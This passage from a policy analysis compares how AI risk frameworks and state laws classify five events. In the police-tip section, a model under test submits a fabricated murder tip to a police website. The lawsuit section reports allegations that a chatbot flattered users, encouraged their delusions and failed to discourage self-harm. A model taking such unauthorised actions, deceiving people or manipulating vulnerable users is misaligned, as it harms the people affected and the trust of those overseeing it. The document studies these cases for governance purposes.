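Critics of the state laws have focused more on the duties the laws impose than on their numerical thresholds. Route Fifty described California's law as weaker than New York's original bill and said it had changed significantly at the urging of powerful AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice, became law. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

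From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, including the limits on computing power and revenue. This required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the harm thresholds. In New York, the supervisory office can use its annual report from 2028 to recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

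## Five events classified under each framework

This section classifies the same five events under each framework to show how the frameworks differ. One event happened in 2026, one is based on allegations in lawsuits from that year, and three are invented.

In the weapon attempt, a man with no training in chemistry uses a newly released general-purpose model to help him plan a chemical weapon. The police arrest him before he makes anything.

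In the counselling case, a distressed woman talks to a general chatbot every night as if it were a therapist, and it encourages delusions that end in serious harm to her. Eight US states made similar allegations against OpenAI in separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states' examples include encouraging paranoia and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide and violence. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's response that it has already built in protections for children. OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and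 the version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce exposure to content such as self-harm.

The police tip dates from 18 July 2026, when Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

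In the hospital error, a faulty update causes a drug-dosing model to treat patients' weights in pounds as kilograms, so it recommends more than double the correct dose for some patients. Forty hospitals use the model, and 60 patients die over a month.

In the loss-of-trust event, shops, councils, charities and campaigners spend six years using AI to write reviews, notices and newsletters. All of this is lawful and little of it is false, but readers can no longer tell who is responsible for what they read. The share of survey respondents who say they trust public information falls from 60% to 45%.

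### The table

Each cell shows, in order, whether the event is misuse, whether it was reasonably foreseeable, and whether it is societal-scale. "Not asked" means the framework has no such test for the event. "Unclear" means its text supports more than one answer or leaves the answer to the assessor. The ISO row applies Guide 51, and the Berkeley row combines the 2022 definition of misuse with the 2025 Profile.

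| Framework | Weapon attempt | Counselling case | Police tip | Hospital error | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Yes / unclear / not asked | Unclear / yes / not asked | No / not asked / not asked | No / not asked / not asked | No / not asked / not asked |
| EU AI Act | Yes / yes / yes | Unclear / yes / no | Unclear / unclear / no | No / yes / probably not | No / yes / probably not |
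| NIST's framework | Yes / yes / unclear | Unclear / yes / no | No / yes / no | No / yes / unclear | No / yes / yes |
| AI 800-1 | Yes / not asked / not asked | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Berkeley guidance | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / no | No / yes / no | No / yes / yes | No / yes / yes |
| MIT repository | Yes / not asked / not asked | No / not asked / not asked | No / not asked / not asked | No / not asked / not asked | No / not asked / not asked |
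| SB 53 | Not asked / yes / yes | No catastrophic risk | No catastrophic risk | Probably no catastrophic risk, despite 60 deaths | No catastrophic risk |

The entries are interpretations, and a lawyer could contest several of them.

### A rare crime and a large number of users

The weapon attempt causes the least disagreement about misuse, because the man means harm and no supplier intended his use. Under Guide 51 the doubt is whether he counts as *foreseeable* misuse, which has to result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Suppose that one user in 50 million tries something like this each year, and that the model has 500 million users:

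500,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 10 attempts a year

Any particular user is extremely unlikely to behave this way, but the supplier can be almost certain that someone will. Guide 51 doesn't specify whether to use the probability for one user or for all users. The probability for all users seems the better choice, since a designer plans for everyone who will use the product. The European paper on use conditions would still let most suppliers ignore such a user because he is breaking the law. The 2025 Profile by Barrett and colleagues is less ambiguous, since it names help with the spread of chemical weapons as an example of misuse that developers should identify.

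The frameworks disagree more about what to compare the model's help with. Suppose no website or textbook offers the same help, but a rival's free model has offered it for a year. Under AI 800-1, the new model adds almost no risk, because the baseline includes other models. Under SB 53, the risk still counts, because getting the same help from another foundation model doesn't exempt it. The EU's definition suggests excluding the risk, since the capability is no longer specific to the most advanced models, but the Code of Practice still requires signatories to identify chemical weapons risks. The Berkeley guidance would list the case regardless of the rival's model.

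The arrest affects whether the developer must report the attempt, but not whether it should have assessed the risk. Nobody was hurt, so the attempt is not a serious incident under the AI Act. It is probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53 either, because a catastrophic risk has to materialise and cause harm. The developer might therefore have no duty under either definition to tell a regulator, even if it learned that its model had helped someone plan a chemical attack.

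### Reliance that the supplier may have wanted

The counselling case is outside AI 800-1 because the woman did not mean to harm anyone. Guide 51 covers innocent misuse, but whether her nightly conversations count as misuse depends on what the supplier intended. They are misuse if the supplier's terms rule out counselling, but intended use if it sells the chatbot as someone to talk to about anything.

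The states' allegations, to the extent that the evidence supports them, make it harder to classify a user's reliance on the chatbot as misuse. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. If the allegations are true, a user who comes to depend on the chatbot is using it much as its design encouraged her to.

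A twelve-year-old in her position would be easier to classify. OpenAI says the product is for people aged 13 and over, so the child's use would be unintended, and Guide 51 expressly includes children's predictable behaviour. Bernard and Hendrix report, however, that the complaints present the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade of safety. Whether or not the child's use was intended, a supplier that followed Guide 51 would have to consider the danger, because the guide covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

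There is little doubt that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI has built safeguards against self-harm content and reminders to take a break, and a company would be unlikely to do that unless it expected distressed or heavy users. Other developers have also had warning from the lawsuits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen complaints against the company, and they filed four more on the day the states sued.

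OpenAI told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those teenagers may use it for comfort as well, so the figure doesn't show how many do. An assessor applying Map 5.1 of NIST's framework would want to know how many conversations involve distress and how often the answers make matters worse.

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to hurt others, and a user who asks for that coaching may well intend harm. AI 800-1 excludes the woman but could cover this user if the danger extended to public safety. The complaints also raise AI agents that act deceptively against the user's intention, which isn't misuse by the user. It would therefore be wrong under most of the frameworks to give all the lawsuits a single label.

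One woman's injury is not societal-scale, though the Berkeley scale could still rate it "high" if it threatened her life. The classification can change when many people have the same experience, because Barrett and colleagues count accumulated harm, and ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the lawsuits. Under SB 53, the number of people affected would make no difference, because agreeing with somebody's delusions is not among the conduct the law lists. Under the AI Act, a signatory to the Code has to consider risks to public mental health, but could argue that flattery is not specific to the most advanced models.

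The states are suing under consumer protection laws, and their main claim concerns what OpenAI told people about safety. They don't need to win any of the arguments above, because a court could find those statements misleading without deciding whether any user misused the product.

### A false tip without a human misuser

Nobody misused Claude Haiku 4.5 in the police tip case. Anthropic was testing its own model, so there was no adversary, which AI 800-1 covers, and no user who misused the model by accident, as the 2022 Berkeley definition would require. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) categorizes the case as Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". The case fits well under "unintended actions", the heading that NIST added alongside misuse and malfunction in its incident management bulletin a few weeks later.

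The misuse is easier to identify if the police department's tip form is treated as the product being misused. The form also has an intended purpose, and false tips are about the most predictable misuse of it. But Guide 51 ties foreseeable misuse to human behaviour, and a model sent this tip. The EU's definition includes interaction between systems, but it covers only the misuse of AI systems, and a web form isn't one.

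It is less clear whether Claude itself was used outside its intended purpose in the EU's sense. The test involved interaction with another system, the police website, but Anthropic had asked the model to perform tasks on whatever page it reached, and filling in a form is an ordinary web task. The Act's terms also exclude models used for research, as Barrett and colleagues point out, whereas their Profile covers models that only a developer's own staff can use. The exclusion probably doesn't apply here because Anthropic already sold Claude Haiku 4.5, but it might apply if an unreleased model did the same thing.

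Whether Anthropic should have foreseen the tip depends on how specifically the event is described, as it did with the child and the forage wagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the model's instructions, which banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". Someone had evidently considered what a model might do on strangers' websites. It is easy to foresee that the model would sooner or later submit a form on one of them, but much harder to foresee that it would claim to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene of a murder when the page contained no description.

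An outsider can't estimate how likely such behaviour was. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. Anthropic could supply those figures for an assessment under Map 5.1, but another company planning a similar test would have to guess the likelihood.

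The MIT repository would probably classify the entity as AI, but intent is harder to classify. The repository defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The made-up tip seems intentional because sending it was how the model completed its task, but any wasted police time seems unintentional because it was not part of the task.

The tip was not a societal-scale event under any of the frameworks. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. Sending false information to the police is not among the crimes listed in SB 53. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer in certain ways, but this does not cover Claude's deception of the police. The tip injured nobody and damaged nothing, so it is not a serious incident in the EU either. The notice came 81 days after the tip. The Philadelphia police called the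 delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but it did not breach any reporting deadline tied to the definitions in the table.

### Sixty deaths and two further tests

The hospital error passes SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, but it must also count as a single incident and meet the conditions on the model's conduct. The families' lawyer would point to one faulty update, and the developer's lawyer to 60 separate prescriptions written by different doctors over a month. The families seem to have the better argument, because correcting the update once would have prevented all the deaths.

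The 60 deaths would probably still not meet the definition's conduct requirement. The model didn't help anyone with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and an accidental dosing error is not murder or assault. Removing the words "single incident", as the federal discussion draft does, would therefore not make the deaths count if the rest of the definition stayed the same. They could count if an unsupervised AI agent had broken into the hospitals' systems and altered the doses. SB 53 may not apply at all if the dosing model is too small or specialised to be a frontier model.

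The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires only one death, so at two deaths a day the hospital error would meet it on the first day. It would not pass California's figure until the 26th day. The provider would still have to notice the error, which could be hard because the 60 deaths are spread across 40 hospitals. That is an average of 1.5 each, so most hospitals would see only one or two, too few to form a clear pattern where people die every week.

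Although the damage spreads from one supplier to 40 customers, the event is probably not a systemic risk in the Act's sense, because confusing pounds with kilograms takes no advanced capability. The Berkeley guidance does treat the event as societal-scale, because it counts correlated failures and doesn't require an unusually capable model to cause them. NIST's framework leaves open whether 60 deaths are harm to society or to individuals, but its advice to stop a system safely while severe harm is occurring applies either way.

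None of the frameworks classifies the event as misuse if the staff used the model as instructed. If the instructions told nurses to check every dose and the nurses stopped checking after months of correct answers, Guide 51 would treat their behaviour as misuse that the supplier should have expected, and the Berkeley guidance would call it accidental misuse. AI 800-1 would still not classify it as misuse.

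### Lawful uses that add up

Everyone involved in the loss of trust used AI lawfully and as its suppliers intended, so there is no misuse to identify and no threat profile to write under AI 800-1. SB 53 doesn't apply because nobody is injured, no property is damaged and the model does none of the things the law lists. The MIT repository covers the event in a subdomain on pollution of the information ecosystem, which is part of its misinformation domain rather than its domain for malicious actors and misuse.

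The ISO row would be different if it used another ISO standard. Guide 51 covers injury and damage, so a loss of trust falls outside it, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess consequences for societies. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) has a clause on "actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". The clause puts benefits and harms under one heading, and system failures and foreseeable misuse under another. A company that follows this standard can therefore record the loss of trust as a harm without saying that any customer misused the system.

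The event is societal-scale under the Berkeley guidance partly because that guidance counts accumulated harm. It also lists damage to societal trust as a factor that can lead to serious harm. The event qualifies under NIST's framework too, because the framework includes harm to society, whether it occurs in a day or over six years. NIST's framework doesn't specify how large a fall in trust must be to count.

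Counting accumulated harm is also difficult for any one company. Suppose that 20 suppliers contributed equally to the fall of 15 percentage points:

15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 points each

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so each supplier could honestly report that its product had no measurable effect on trust. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to take on the assessments for which they have much better information or capability than others in the value chain. That would give the job to model developers rather than the shops and charities, but even a large developer sees only how people use its own models. Somebody outside the industry would probably have to measure the total effect.

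The AI Act comes closer to covering the event than the table indicates. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole and doesn't require misuse. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can write newsletters. If researchers found that only the newest models could write text that readers mistook for a neighbour's, the Act might cover the event, at least until cheaper models caught up.

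### What published crosswalks leave out

A crosswalk matches the parts of one framework with the parts of another, so that a company can reuse earlier work. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for its own framework. NIST reviews them before posting, but states that a listing is not an endorsement and doesn't mean that either document fully covers the other. None of the crosswalks covers Guide 51, AI 800-1, the MIT repository or SB 53. The only one that covers the EU's AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and compares characteristics of trustworthy AI rather than definitions of misuse.

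Microsoft provided the *NIST AI RMF to ISO/IEC FDIS 42001 AI Management system Crosswalk*, which pairs each of NIST's outcomes with the titles of ISO clauses. It matches Map 1.1, on context, with several clauses on impact assessment, including "Assessing societal impacts of AI systems". It matches Map 5.1, where the organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, only with the clauses on AI risk assessment and the impact assessment process. Someone who relied on the pairings could list a loss of public trust under Map 1.1 and then overlook the clause on societal impacts when rating that loss under Map 5.1.

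Sections with matching titles can also differ in meaning. The *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) from INCITS, a US standards committee, links NIST's whole Map function to an ISO clause called "Understanding the organization and its context". In the ISO clause, "context" means the organisation's circumstances, such as its market, regulators and contracts. In Map, it mainly means the setting in which people will use the system. For the dosing model, an assessor following the ISO clause would examine the developer's contracts with hospitals, while one following Map would consider a ward at night with two nurses on duty. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), which uses a draft of the ISO standard, pairs NIST's broad categories with clauses that have titles like "General" and "Recording and reporting".

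The comparisons between NIST's framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are more careful. Japan AISI and NIST's *Crosswalk 1* (2024) puts definitions of terms such as "reliability" and "robustness" next to the Japanese principles. Those terms are useful for the hospital error but don't help decide who has misused a system. The companion document on concepts, Japan AISI and NIST's *Crosswalk 2* (2024), describes similarities and differences in words. It says that "No differences noted" means only that the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference, and some may still exist.

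In the 2025 Berkeley Profile, Barrett and colleagues write that their term "frontier model" corresponds approximately to a dual-use foundation model in the revoked US executive order and to a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the AI Act. The approximation works for the largest models, but a model with 30 billion parameters, modest training and unusually strong chemistry capabilities could be dual-use under the American definition and stay well below the amount of computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the man in the weapon attempt had used that model, AI 800-1 would have advised its developer to plan for misuse like his, but the EU's rules on systemic risk might not have applied.
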